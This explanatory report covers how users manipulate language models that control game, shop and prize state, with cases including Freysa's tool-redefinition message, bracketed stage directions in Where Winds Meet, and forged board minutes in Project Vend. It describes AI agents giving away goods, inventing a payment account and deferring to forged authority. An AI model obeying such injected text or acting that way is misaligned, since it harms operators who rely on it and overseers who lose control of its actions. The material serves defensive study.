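# Security of language models that control the state of games and simulations

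## What does it mean for a language model to control an application's state?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Some developers of games, training simulations and customer-service systems use these models only to write dialogue. Others let the model's output determine what happens, such as whether a player has finished a quest, a character hands over a key, or a customer gets a refund. Users then have a reason to persuade the model to give them a favourable outcome. The security problem is how to let users talk freely without letting talk alone change facts that it shouldn't.

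The application state is the set of stored facts that the program treats as true, such as inventories, balances, scores and quest flags (stored yes-or-no values, such as whether the player has freed the prisoner). In a conventional game, ordinary code changes the state by fixed rules. A door opens if the inventory contains the key, and nothing the player says can open it otherwise. Non-player characters (NPCs), which the program runs, speak lines that a writer prepared in advance. If a language model generates those lines instead, the door still follows the same rule. Players can talk their way through the door only if a developer connects the model's output to the stored facts.

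### From a typed sentence to a stored fact

Suppose a language model writes a gatekeeper's lines in a game, and a player types that the captain has sent him and the gate should open. The program sends the model this message as part of a single, longer input. The input starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to play a gruff gatekeeper and admit only the bearer of the royal seal. A description of the relevant state follows (the gate is shut, and the player carries a rope and twelve coins), then the conversation so far, and finally the new message.

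Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running models, describes how a program joins messages into one input. The program holds the messages as a list, each with the role of system, user or assistant, where the assistant is the model. A template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, with marker tokens to show where each speaker begins. A final marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the sequence from there. The developer's rule about the seal and the player's story about the captain therefore reach the model as tokens in the same sequence, distinguished only by markers and position.

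The model keeps no record between inputs, so the program has to send everything relevant each time. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) describes an automated game master, the narrator and referee of a role-playing game. Its first version joined all the game's details into one long string and appended the entire conversation to every query, so the queries grew as the game went on. Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) kept the queries short in *CriticaLLM*. During exploration, their game master receives the theme, a plot summary, a description of the room, the players' positions and what each can see, any enemies present, and the last three phases of play. The model also writes the summaries, so it works from an abridged copy of the state that it partly wrote itself, while the full state is in the program's memory. If an earlier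 reply wrongly accepted a player's claim and the error got into a summary, the next input includes it as fact.

The model's output is also text, which the program can print or search for something to act on. To make the search reliable, developers often ask the model for JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, so that the code can show one field to the player and use another internally.

### Three wirings

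Model authority is the set of state changes that a model's output can cause without an independent check. Developers connect models to application state in roughly three ways, given here in order of increasing authority.

In the most cautious design, the model only narrates, and its output goes only to the screen. The gatekeeper may say that the gate is open, but the gate stays shut because the code found no seal in the player's inventory. The player may feel cheated when the narration contradicts the game, but he gains no advantage from it.

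Other designs have the model return a judgement that the program acts on. Developers have good reason to want this, because fixed rules cannot make semantic judgements (those that depend on understanding language), such as whether a speech was persuasive or an apology sincere. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus game built to study players' mental effort. One part ends when the player convinces a non-player character to approve a budget. In another, the player tries to befriend a student voiced by GPT-4.1-mini. The system prompt sets the student's favourability at 20 and asks for two fields in every turn, a reply and a whole number between −5 and 15 for the change in favourability. At 100, the student agrees to become the player's partner and that part ends. Six replies with the maximum increase are enough to reach this. If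 the limits are set only in the prompt and the code does not also reject larger numbers, a single reply worth 80 points is enough.

A model's verdict can also determine which inputs the application accepts. A judge model is a second language model that decides whether to allow an input, action or output. In Berlaimont and colleagues' game, a judge model labels each action the player types as valid or invalid. The program forwards valid actions to the game master and returns invalid ones to the player with a reason.

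A model has the widest authority when it can make tool calls, which are structured commands that the model outputs and the surrounding program carries out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes five steps: the application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model returns a call that names a tool and supplies its arguments; the application runs the corresponding code; the application sends the result back; and the model writes its reply or makes another call. The guide's examples include tools that look up the weather and issue refunds for a lost order.

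*You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes a game master that is a language model and changes the game's state by calling functions. When a player wants to put something new in the inventory, the model calls add_item, which updates the stored inventory. Another function, create_npc, places a new character in the scene. The code behind use_item checks each request against the stored state. In the paper's sample dialogue, a player asks to drink a potion of super speed, and the call to use_item fails because the inventory holds only a potion of super strength. add_item has no stored fact to check because the item is new, so the model's reading of the conversation triggers the change. The model can therefore have more authority over some functions than others in the same program.

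A tool call is only text until the application's code executes it, so having tools does not by itself give a model authority over the state. The code can treat each call as a proposed change and leave acceptance to a validator, which is program code that applies fixed rules. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) describes a game engine built this way, and a later section covers such designs. Unguarded tool calls rank highest here because they let the model choose the function and fill in the item, the amount or the account, while a verdict affects only one fact that the developer chose beforehand. A narrow verdict can still do more damage than a broad set of tools if money depends on the verdict.

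Research prototypes range from models that only produce dialogue to agents whose main purpose is to act. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) is a mapping study, a survey that counts what other studies built and measured. It screened 377 records and analysed 42 papers. Of these, 29 (69 per cent) ground the model in the state of the game world, usually by writing a summary of that state into the prompt. The designs differ in whether the model can also change the state. Fifteen papers confine the model to dialogue, and another fifteen let it emit both speech and action commands, which the game engine parses and executes. Ten more study agents that mainly act without conversation. Structured output is common (33 papers), but only seven papers use tool or function calling as a control component. The survey drew on three academic databases and left out industry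 reports, so these figures describe research. They also extend beyond game characters, since 22 of the 42 papers concern simulations and autonomous agents more broadly and don't centre on a player-facing character.

### When the state is consequential

Application state is consequential when changing it matters outside one conversation, whether to other players, an economy, money or a record. A player who manipulates the model in a solo game to get a magic sword mostly spoils the game for himself. But if the same game posts completion times to a public leaderboard, the flag for the final quest is consequential, because other people's rankings depend on it.

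In a shared online world, a sword can affect other players, since its owner can sell it to them or use it against them. An NPC's attitude can affect them too. Mian and colleagues point out that a hostile player who influences a character's state in a multiplayer game may affect everyone who meets that character later in the session. In a training simulation, a model might play an angry customer and then grade how the trainee handles the complaint. The grade goes into a personnel file, and an employer relies on it.

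A language model's control over state is clear when the application holds money. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu et al., 2026) tests shop assistants whose tools read and change a database of orders and refunds. In one scenario, a customer tries to get a refund paid out as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the approval that the shop's policy requires. If the assistant makes the tool call, it creates the gift card.

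### The user as adversary

The adversary in this report is the user, who usually attacks by direct prompt injection, typing text that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. Many studies of attacks on language models instead concern indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will later process. A user can also inject a prompt without intending to. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of security risks for applications that use language models, includes inputs that trigger unexpected behaviour by accident. It also states that the severity of a successful injection depends largely on the business context and on how much agency the developers gave the model.

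This user is allowed to type anything. In a game about persuasion, lying to the gatekeeper is part of the game, so the sentence about the captain is a legitimate move and may also be an attack, which its wording doesn't reveal. The same problem is more uncomfortable in a shop, where a customer's sad story may well be true.

An attacker may know very little about the system. The simulated attackers of Hashemi Rad and colleagues can't see the policy or the tools. They can only converse, but they adapt to each refusal and keep trying, by appealing to urgency, claiming authority or saying that a previous agent already approved the request. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, argue that the standard test for such agents makes them look safer than they are, because it assumes a user with no strategy. They instead model a better-informed user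 who plans around the written policy. To cancel a flight that the rules don't allow him to cancel, this user might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that his ticket is in the cheapest class.

Repeated attempts also help the player. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, or about 65 per cent after ten attempts and 88 per cent after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, so the gain is smaller than the formula suggests. Nakash and colleagues ran each attack four times and estimated how often at least one of several runs would succeed. Against an agent that used GPT-4o to handle airline bookings, they estimated 70.0 per cent for one run, 79.2 for two and 83.8 for three. If the runs were independent, the figure for two would be 91 per cent. Presumably some forbidden requests nearly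 always succeed and others hardly ever do. Even so, a player needs to succeed only once, and he loses almost nothing by failing if he can reload a saved game or start a new conversation.

### False state, leaked secrets, offensive content

Three kinds of harm can follow, and they call for different remedies. General security work uses a similar division. According to the OECD's summary, the attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy, and adds misuse for generative models.

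False state is a failure of integrity in which the program's records show something untrue, such as a finished quest that nobody finished or a debt that nobody owes. *StateGate* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long chains of tasks, distinguishes the claimed state, which the agent writes as its own account of its progress, from the authoritative state, which the surrounding program maintains and the agent is not permitted to alter. In these terms, false state arises when a wrong claim enters the authoritative state. A design can admit many such errors without any attacker. Song and colleagues gave their game master 30 short dialogues and checked whether it produced the correct state afterwards. It did so in 46 per cent of cases on average when it had functions for changing the state, and in only 27 per cent when GPT-4 updated the state without them. These results are from 2024, and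 newer models may well do better.

A secret leaks when the model's output gives the user information that the developer meant to withhold, such as the murderer's name, the system prompt, or another customer's address. Even a model that only narrates can leak a secret if the program has put it in the model's input. Shiomi, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking LLM-Based NPCs into Spilling Secrets*, instructed a nobleman NPC to hide his past in a group called the Shadow Council, tried 30 messages on him, and counted three leaks. The count is generous, because the nobleman never plainly confesses in those three replies, and in one he accuses the player of having belonged to the Council. The model was also very small, at 3.8 billion parameters, and each attempt stopped after one message, so the experiment shows that an instruction to keep a secret can fail but gives little evidence of how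 often.

Offensive content is the harm best known to the public. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to break its own rules on harmful content, and it can lead to abuse or sexual material in a product meant for children. Berlaimont and colleagues mention that AI Dungeon, an early text adventure run by a language model, had moderation problems and generated inappropriate content. Such content is also a commercial problem for studios. Mian and colleagues note that a studio cannot guarantee an age rating when its characters might say almost anything.

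A defence that works well against offensive content may do nothing to protect the state, because a slur doesn't change an account balance and a customer can obtain a forbidden refund in polite language. Researchers on NPCs have so far given little attention to either kind of defence. Of the 42 papers in the mapping study, two (5 per cent) have a safety filter or other guardrail as a working part of the system. One is a child-safety simulation that nobody has stress-tested against adversarial input. The usual remedy, used in 37 papers, is to write a persona and role into the system prompt, which Mian and colleagues describe as easy to implement but vulnerable to adversarial input. Only two papers address jailbreaking by players, and both report it in systems that people were playing.

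## What have players and customers done to systems built this way?

Players and customers have talked language models into handing over game rewards, a prize of about $47,000 and most of a vending machine's stock. These cases can be compared by which state was at stake, who could change it, what the user did and what was lost. In another case, a chat game whose players wanted explicit replies, no stored fact seems to have changed, so it is useful mainly as a contrast.

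### Friendship and gifts in Where Winds Meet

*Where Winds Meet* is a free role-playing game set in tenth-century China. Everstone Studio developed it, and NetEase published it on 14 November 2025. Two weeks later it had more than nine million players, according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *Where Winds Meet Players Are Using the ‘Solid Snake Method’*. Writers scripted the main story and major characters, but a language model supplies the lines of some minor characters. Players can type or say anything to these minor characters.

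The game state at stake is each character's friendship rank, which runs from Stranger to Revered, and the gifts that depend on it. A befriended character sends the player items every week by in-game mail. All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* lists a card that adds one point of Musicality and a book that adds one point of Intelligence. The rank rises when the game treats the character's problem as solved, and a hint above the chat window indicates what would solve it. One guard needs to regain hope of finding a wife, and an arrogant officer has to accept orders from someone who poses as his superior. Deciding whether the guard has regained hope requires interpreting the conversation, so a language model presumably does it, either the one that plays the character or a separate one.

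Players found two ways to get the rank without solving anything, and PCGamesN reported both. The first is to repeat the character's last few words as a question. Norton (2025), in *Where Winds Meet players are fooling AI NPCs*, describes a character who wanted a safe place to store food. The player echoed him for nine replies without suggesting a place, and the character then thanked the player and became his friend. The second is to copy the characters' habit of describing their own gestures in brackets, by writing bracketed stage directions that declare the task done. In an example from Mein-MMO's *A player discovers how to outsmart every NPC in Where Winds Meet*, a man was looking for his two brothers and his father. The player narrated their sudden arrival, and the man thanked him.

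Neither method is reliable. According to Robots Over Dinosaurs' article, a bracketed claim to have guessed a riddle worked only some of the time. It also says that some players resorted to such claims after the character had given them impossible clues, such as saying that a two-word answer was one word. All Things How's *Why Qin Caiwei Is So Hard to Befriend in Where Winds Meet* says that Qin Caiwei often rejects the shortcut and goes back to telling her story. But a player she rejects can start again with a button above the chat.

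The developer's code is not public, so every published explanation of the cause is inferred from how the characters behave, and these explanations conflict. Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* claims that the program has no quest conditions behind these chats and that the model alone determines when to give the reward. All Things How describes a hidden check for a particular "win condition". Both could be partly right if the hidden check is itself a model evaluating the conversation. That model might have trouble distinguishing a success the player only narrated from one he earned.

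The reports also disagree about what the tasks are. Norton calls most of them fetch quests, in which the player has to find an object and bring it back. Spilled describes them as problems that the player solves by talking, so the right response to the man with the food would be to suggest a cellar. How serious the exploit is depends on which description is correct. If a treasure chest exists in the game world, a player who falsely claims to have found it has evaded a rule that a few lines of code could enforce by checking a stored fact. If the chest exists only in the conversation, the program has nothing to check, and narrating its discovery is close to what the game asks the player to do. All Things How's account of the lonely guard fits the second description better. Players gained his friendship by sincerely encouraging him, by inventing a secret admirer for him, and sometimes with a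 fake pregnancy.

By every account, the harm was small. Norton says that the gifts "aren't hugely important", and Spilled calls the rewards extremely minor. GamingBolt's *What’s the Deal With Where Winds Meet’s NPC Chatbots?* adds that the chatbots can do little to affect the wider world or the player's own progress. The chats are optional, and no player appears to have been harmed by another gaining an extra point of Musicality. The case is worth knowing because unsupported claims in a chat window changed stored facts in a commercial game with millions of players.

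### Freysa and the $47,000 prize

Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, gave a language model the same kind of decision with real money at stake. Anyone could pay in the cryptocurrency ether to send a message to the model, which controlled a prize pool, and whoever got it to release the pool would keep the money. The organisers published the prompt and the source code. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, calls the game in effect a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive.

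The state at stake was therefore the balance of the pool, which the model controlled through two tools, approveTransfer and rejectTransfer. Calling approveTransfer sent the whole balance to the author of the message and ended the game. The protection consisted of an instruction in the model's prompt. As quoted in The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), it stated that the model would fail if it decided to send the money, whatever anyone said, and that this rule could not change under any circumstances.

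Most players tried to persuade the model to set aside its rule. One approach was to pose as a security auditor, and another was to argue that approving the transfer would lay a foundation of trust between humanity and the machine. The winner, who used the name p0pular.eth, instead redefined the model's tools. Willison extracted from the site's code a log of what he thinks was the winning conversation. In the last message, the player imitates the end of one session and the start of another at an administrator's terminal, then demands a tool call with no refusal or explanation. The player next states that the approving tool is for money coming in and the rejecting tool is for money going out, and offers to contribute $100 to the treasury. The model called approveTransfer, and the program paid out the pool.

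The false description made that call seem consistent with the instruction to protect the treasury, so the player never had to persuade the model to break its rule. The description did not change what the function in the program did. The program could also have checked whether the $100 had been received, or only offered, before it moved any money.

The published figures mostly agree. Willison and The Block both count 195 participants and 482 messages. The Block puts the prize at $47,316.05 and Willison at around $45,000. Rounding or ether's exchange rate could explain the difference. According to The Block, the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78 per cent more, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the pool. By that rule, the 482nd message should have cost 10 × 1.0078^481, or about $420, which is close to the $444.36 that Willison gives. The size of the prize is not in doubt,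 but the fees alone don't account for all of it. The fees for all 482 messages come to roughly $53,000, and 70 per cent of that is $37,000, about $10,000 less than the reported prize. The organisers may have added a starting sum, or ether may have risen against the dollar during the week.

The organisers had offered the money as a contest prize, and most of it came from the other players' fees. Still, the model refused 481 of 482 messages (99.8 per cent), and the one it accepted emptied the pool. The rising fee made it expensive for any one person to keep trying, unlike the free reset in *Where Winds Meet*, and the average participant sent only two or three messages. But the fee from each failed attempt also increased the prize, and the winner's last message won him about a hundred times what it cost.

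Freysa is a single success against a single prompt, so it doesn't show how often a similar instruction would fail in other systems. Its players also had unusually good information, because the published code included the exact names of both tools, which the winning message uses. A customer of an ordinary shop would have to guess those names or get the model to reveal them.

### Explicit replies in RyzaChat

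In August 2026 the Japanese company SpiralAI warned players of RyzaChat, a role-playing game for phones in which they converse with Reisalin "Ryza" Stout, the heroine of *Atelier Ryza*. Zotomayor (2026) reports in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players* that the company confirmed cases of prompt injection. Players had written messages designed to force explicit, harmful or out-of-character replies that the game would normally restrict.

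The complaint doesn't involve any inventory, balance or score. The model's only relevant power was to choose the words on the screen, and these players wanted the words. The harm is to the character's reputation and to the people who own her, and Zotomayor doesn't quantify it. SpiralAI responded by citing its terms of service, which forbid players to circumvent technical restrictions or use the generated messages for obscene purposes. It asked players to stop and said that it would act with the relevant authorities in serious cases. The same statement condemned players who had extracted character assets and voice clips from the game's files, which is ordinary reverse engineering and would be possible even if Ryza's lines came from a script.

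In *Where Winds Meet* and Freysa, harm occurs when the program carries out a change. Code can refuse the change at that moment, and a game's operator can usually correct a false friendship rank later. An explicit reply does its harm when the player reads it or posts a screenshot, and by then it is too late for code to block it. SpiralAI can try to catch the text before it appears, or act against the player who asked for it. Terms of service give the company grounds to act against a player it has identified, but they don't prevent further explicit replies.

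The two kinds of exploit can nevertheless use the same method. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) shows a player using bracketed stage directions to draw a character into a mildly erotic scene. The character followed each direction and continued from it. Other players used bracketed stage directions to complete quests.

### Anthropic's shop

In Project Vend, one model received both kinds of request. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. Employees dealt with the model, which was called Claudius, through the office chat program Slack.

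The state at risk was the shop's prices, discounts, stock and money. Claudius decided what to sell and could change prices on the checkout system. It also kept notes of the current balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history was too long to fit in its input. The system prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Humans restocked the shelves, and the email tool could not reach real suppliers. But nothing prevented Claudius from selling an item for less than it had paid.

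Customers got concessions from Claudius mostly by asking. They persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes, and other customers then cited those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

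The same employees also tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances. Claudius refused these requests but still granted discounts. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to do so.

The shop lost money, though persuasion was only one of the causes. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than they had cost, after quoting prices without any research. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15. The shop would have lost some of this money even if every customer had been honest, and Anthropic does not say how much the discounts alone cost.

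### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers a larger operation, with two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost. It also got customer-tracking software, a web browser for checking prices, and a tool for creating payment links so that it could collect money before ordering goods. It still needed a human to pay for purchases. Its new instructions required it to research a product's price and delivery time before making an offer. Anthropic added no classifiers or other new guardrails against manipulation.

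Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model, set sales targets and decided on financial requests. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop revenue just as discounts do. Some of the generosity had evidently shifted from discounts and free items to refunds and store credits. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its manager.

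The shop improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The models, tools and instructions all changed in the same period, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the new procedures, and the drop in unwise discounts to better prompts. It also reports that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because employees asked for them less.

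Those employees also tricked Claudius during a vote on a name for the manager. One of them claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name, and Claudius accepted the claim. Someone then proposed changing the winning name to include that of a colleague, Mihir, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and restore Seymour. A vote count is simple to store, and a program that recorded one vote per person would have determined the result correctly.

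Another employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The request was friendly and plausible, and no one had deceived the two agents, but neither checked whether the contract was legal. Both were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic then let people outside the company use the shop. The *Wall Street Journal* had a machine in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025, and the columnist Joanna Stern wrote an account that To Vima republished. Claudius again ordered the stock and set the prices. It started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. The machine had no locks or sensors, so a human logged the stock and customers paid on trust.

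The journalists first tested the phase-one setup with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people were in the chat, but then Stern let in nearly 70 colleagues. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day when everything was free. Another journalist invented a company rule, told Claudius it was breaking that rule, and demanded that it stop charging, so Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

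A console costs several times $80, so an $80 limit should have sent the order to a human for approval. The limit applied only to what Claudius could spend, so it did not address the larger weakness, which was that Claudius could still cut the price of everything already in the machine to zero.

After a week the journalists got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine came back with forged documents. One presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newsroom. Others were minutes of a board meeting at which the directors, all people in the chat, had supposedly suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, its manager, who discussed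 it with Claudius and then accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

The supervising agent failed because it learned of the board's decision from Claudius and had no independent record of who sat on the board. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its input filled up with instructions and conversations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic sells. Neither company reports testing these explanations, and the length of the input does not obviously explain why the forged minutes worked, since a new employee might also have believed them.

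Stern reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version, while Slashdot's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may explain the difference. The sums are trivial for both companies, and the journalists had an open invitation to cause trouble. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within a year this kind of business had led to AI-run stores and cafes, whose customers have not agreed to take part in a stress test and whose losses are ordinary business losses.

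The cases support conclusions of different strength, partly because outsiders can inspect some of the systems and not others.

| Case | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| *Where Winds Meet*, 2025 | Unsupported claims in chat raised friendship ranks and brought gifts in a commercial game | Which part of the program made the decision; any serious damage |
| Freysa, 2024 | A false description of a tool released about $47,000 despite a prompt that forbade it | How often a similar prompt would fail |
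| RyzaChat, 2026 | Players also use prompt injection purely to obtain forbidden text | Any false state; whether warnings deter players |
| Project Vend, Anthropic's offices, 2025 | A model that refused harmful requests still gave away discounts and goods | Which of the later changes reduced the losses |
| Project Vend, newsroom, 2025 | Forged documents got past both the shopkeeper and the model supervising it | How a shop with price limits in its code would have fared |

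## Why do rules written in the prompt fail to bind the model?

Freysa's prompt instructed the model never to release the money, and the model released it anyway. A rule in a system prompt, unlike a condition in ordinary code, only makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. The player's message is part of the same input and shifts the same probabilities.

### Markers in a single sequence

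The model processes the system prompt, the user's messages and the markers between them as one sequence of tokens. It computes each new token from everything before it, and nothing prevents a user's sentence from influencing the result more than a rule in the system prompt. To the extent that the model gives the system prompt priority, it does so because developers trained it on conversations in which the replies follow the system text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) accordingly describes role labels as conventions.

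Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the markers of five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its final reply. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only what the markers changed. Next they put an entire conversation about gardening, including the assistant's reasoning, inside user markers. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an 85 per cent probability of being the model's own reasoning and 2 per cent of being user text. The probability of reasoning had also been 85 per cent with the correct markers.

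In this test, a text's style outweighed its label. This matters for security because an attacker controls the style but not the markers. When Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, about 61 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 10 per cent when they kept the forged argument but removed phrasing typical of the model's own reasoning. Plain statements about who had written a passage also shifted the classifier's output. This may help explain why the winning message in Freysa, which imitated an administrator's session, worked, although nobody has reported running the classifier on it.

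Ye and colleagues also found that text registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the input, and that adding system markers made no difference. A rule near the end of a long system prompt may therefore influence the model less than its author expects. The classifier work covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may track the markers better. A simple classifier can also miss information that a model stores in another form.

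### The comparison with a database query

Databases have a similar problem. Suppose a shop's website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a customer types as his name. A customer who types part of a command instead of a name can make the database run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as part of the command.

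The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns that comparing the two can lead developers to expect an equivalent remedy. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a program can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and it could treat any part of that text as an instruction. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

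David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. The gatekeeper from the first section fits this description if the model can open the gate and the player can't.

The comparison fails for a second reason, which would remain even if a model's input had slots. The shop's developer knows in advance that a name is data, but the same words in a conversation can be information at one moment and an instruction at another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant retrieves while its system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same email is only something to read in one conversation but implies a directive to share the details in another.

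Researchers have tried to measure and improve how well models separate instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation and a way to estimate how well a model meets it. The test inserts an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the text to be processed. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the internal design of models to keep the two apart, then applies the test to them with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. Such a design could be useful in a program that summarises emails. It suits a game less well, because the player's message is meant to tell his character what to do and can't simply go into the part of the input that the model should never act on.

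### A false claim looks like a move

In interactive fiction, the developer wants the player's words to change the story. "I show the guard my rope" and "I show the guard the royal seal" have the same form, and a player might properly type either. If the player has a rope but no seal, only the stored inventory shows that the second sentence is false. A model that is given the inventory can reject that sentence. But a player may also say that his cousin serves in the guardhouse, and the stored state contains nothing about cousins. A human game master might well accept the cousin and build a scene around him. A prompt that tells the model to reject every such invention would spoil the game, but if the prompt allows reasonable inventions, the model has to decide what is reasonable.

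Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, tested how a player's wording affects a model's rulings. In *Call of Cthulhu*, a tabletop game of horror and investigation, a risky action requires a dice roll, while a routine one succeeds without a roll. The researchers asked 22 models to decide whether actions required a roll, using 5,376 short statements by players. Each action appeared in four versions. One stated it plainly, one claimed expertise, one gave a plausible but irrelevant reason why it should be easy, and one played down the risk and often announced success. No version told the model to ignore its instructions or asked for anything forbidden.

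Across all wordings, including plain ones, the models waived an average of 9.26 per cent of the required rolls. The wording made a large difference to some models. GPT-5.4 waived the roll for 8 per cent of plain statements and 43 per cent of those with an irrelevant reason. It never demanded a roll for a routine action, so all its errors favoured the player, though the routine actions may have been easier to recognise. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 made more errors overall than GPT-5 (18.2 against 14.3 per cent), while the later GPT-5.5 made fewer (7.2 per cent). Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong in 3.1 per cent of cases.

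Language models wrote the statements, and experienced players and game masters checked them. Each test was a single decision, whereas a real player who fails can rephrase and try again. Chen and colleagues also left out persuasion and other social skills, because human game masters judge them differently. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the results therefore don't cover the semantic judgements that developers most need a language model to make.

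A character that accepts a false claim can also damage the puzzle. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, discuss *Vaudeville*, a commercial detective game in which players question suspects voiced by a language model. Based on observed play, they report that players can push characters into contradicting established facts. A player then can't tell whether a suspect's statement is a clue or an error. The observation covers one game, and they give no rate.

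### The pull towards agreement

Training is another reason models may accept what a player says. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to adapt its output to please the user, even when that makes the output wrong. The usual explanation, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), is that training on human feedback rewards replies people approve of, whether or not they are true. The paper also warns that the concept is unclear, and notes that one research team replaced the word with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of its paper.

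*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a stricter definition of one form, sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim after correctly answering a neutral question. To test the gatekeeper this way, a tester would first ask the model whether the player has the seal. If it correctly says no but opens the gate once the player claims to have it, ignorance can't be the explanation. The reports on *Where Winds Meet* don't include such a neutral question, so the characters that thanked players for imaginary help may have been agreeing with the player, or their models may have taken the narration as a true account of events.

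The role a developer writes for a model can make it more sycophantic. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open-weight models 275 different personas, scored each persona for agreeableness with a personality questionnaire, and tested it on 4,950 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. They report that a persona's agreeableness reliably predicted how sycophantic the model became. The largest model had 20 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems. If it does, a warm, obliging shopkeeper would be easier to talk into a discount than a gruff one.

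Rules may also loosen once a model treats its situation as fiction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* reports a 2026 finding by the security vendor LayerX that six AI browsers and plugins gave away login credentials after a web page had led them to treat the situation as a game. Game developers can't treat a sudden shift into fiction as a warning sign, as browser developers might, because every conversation in a game already takes place inside a fiction.

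### Secrets in the system prompt

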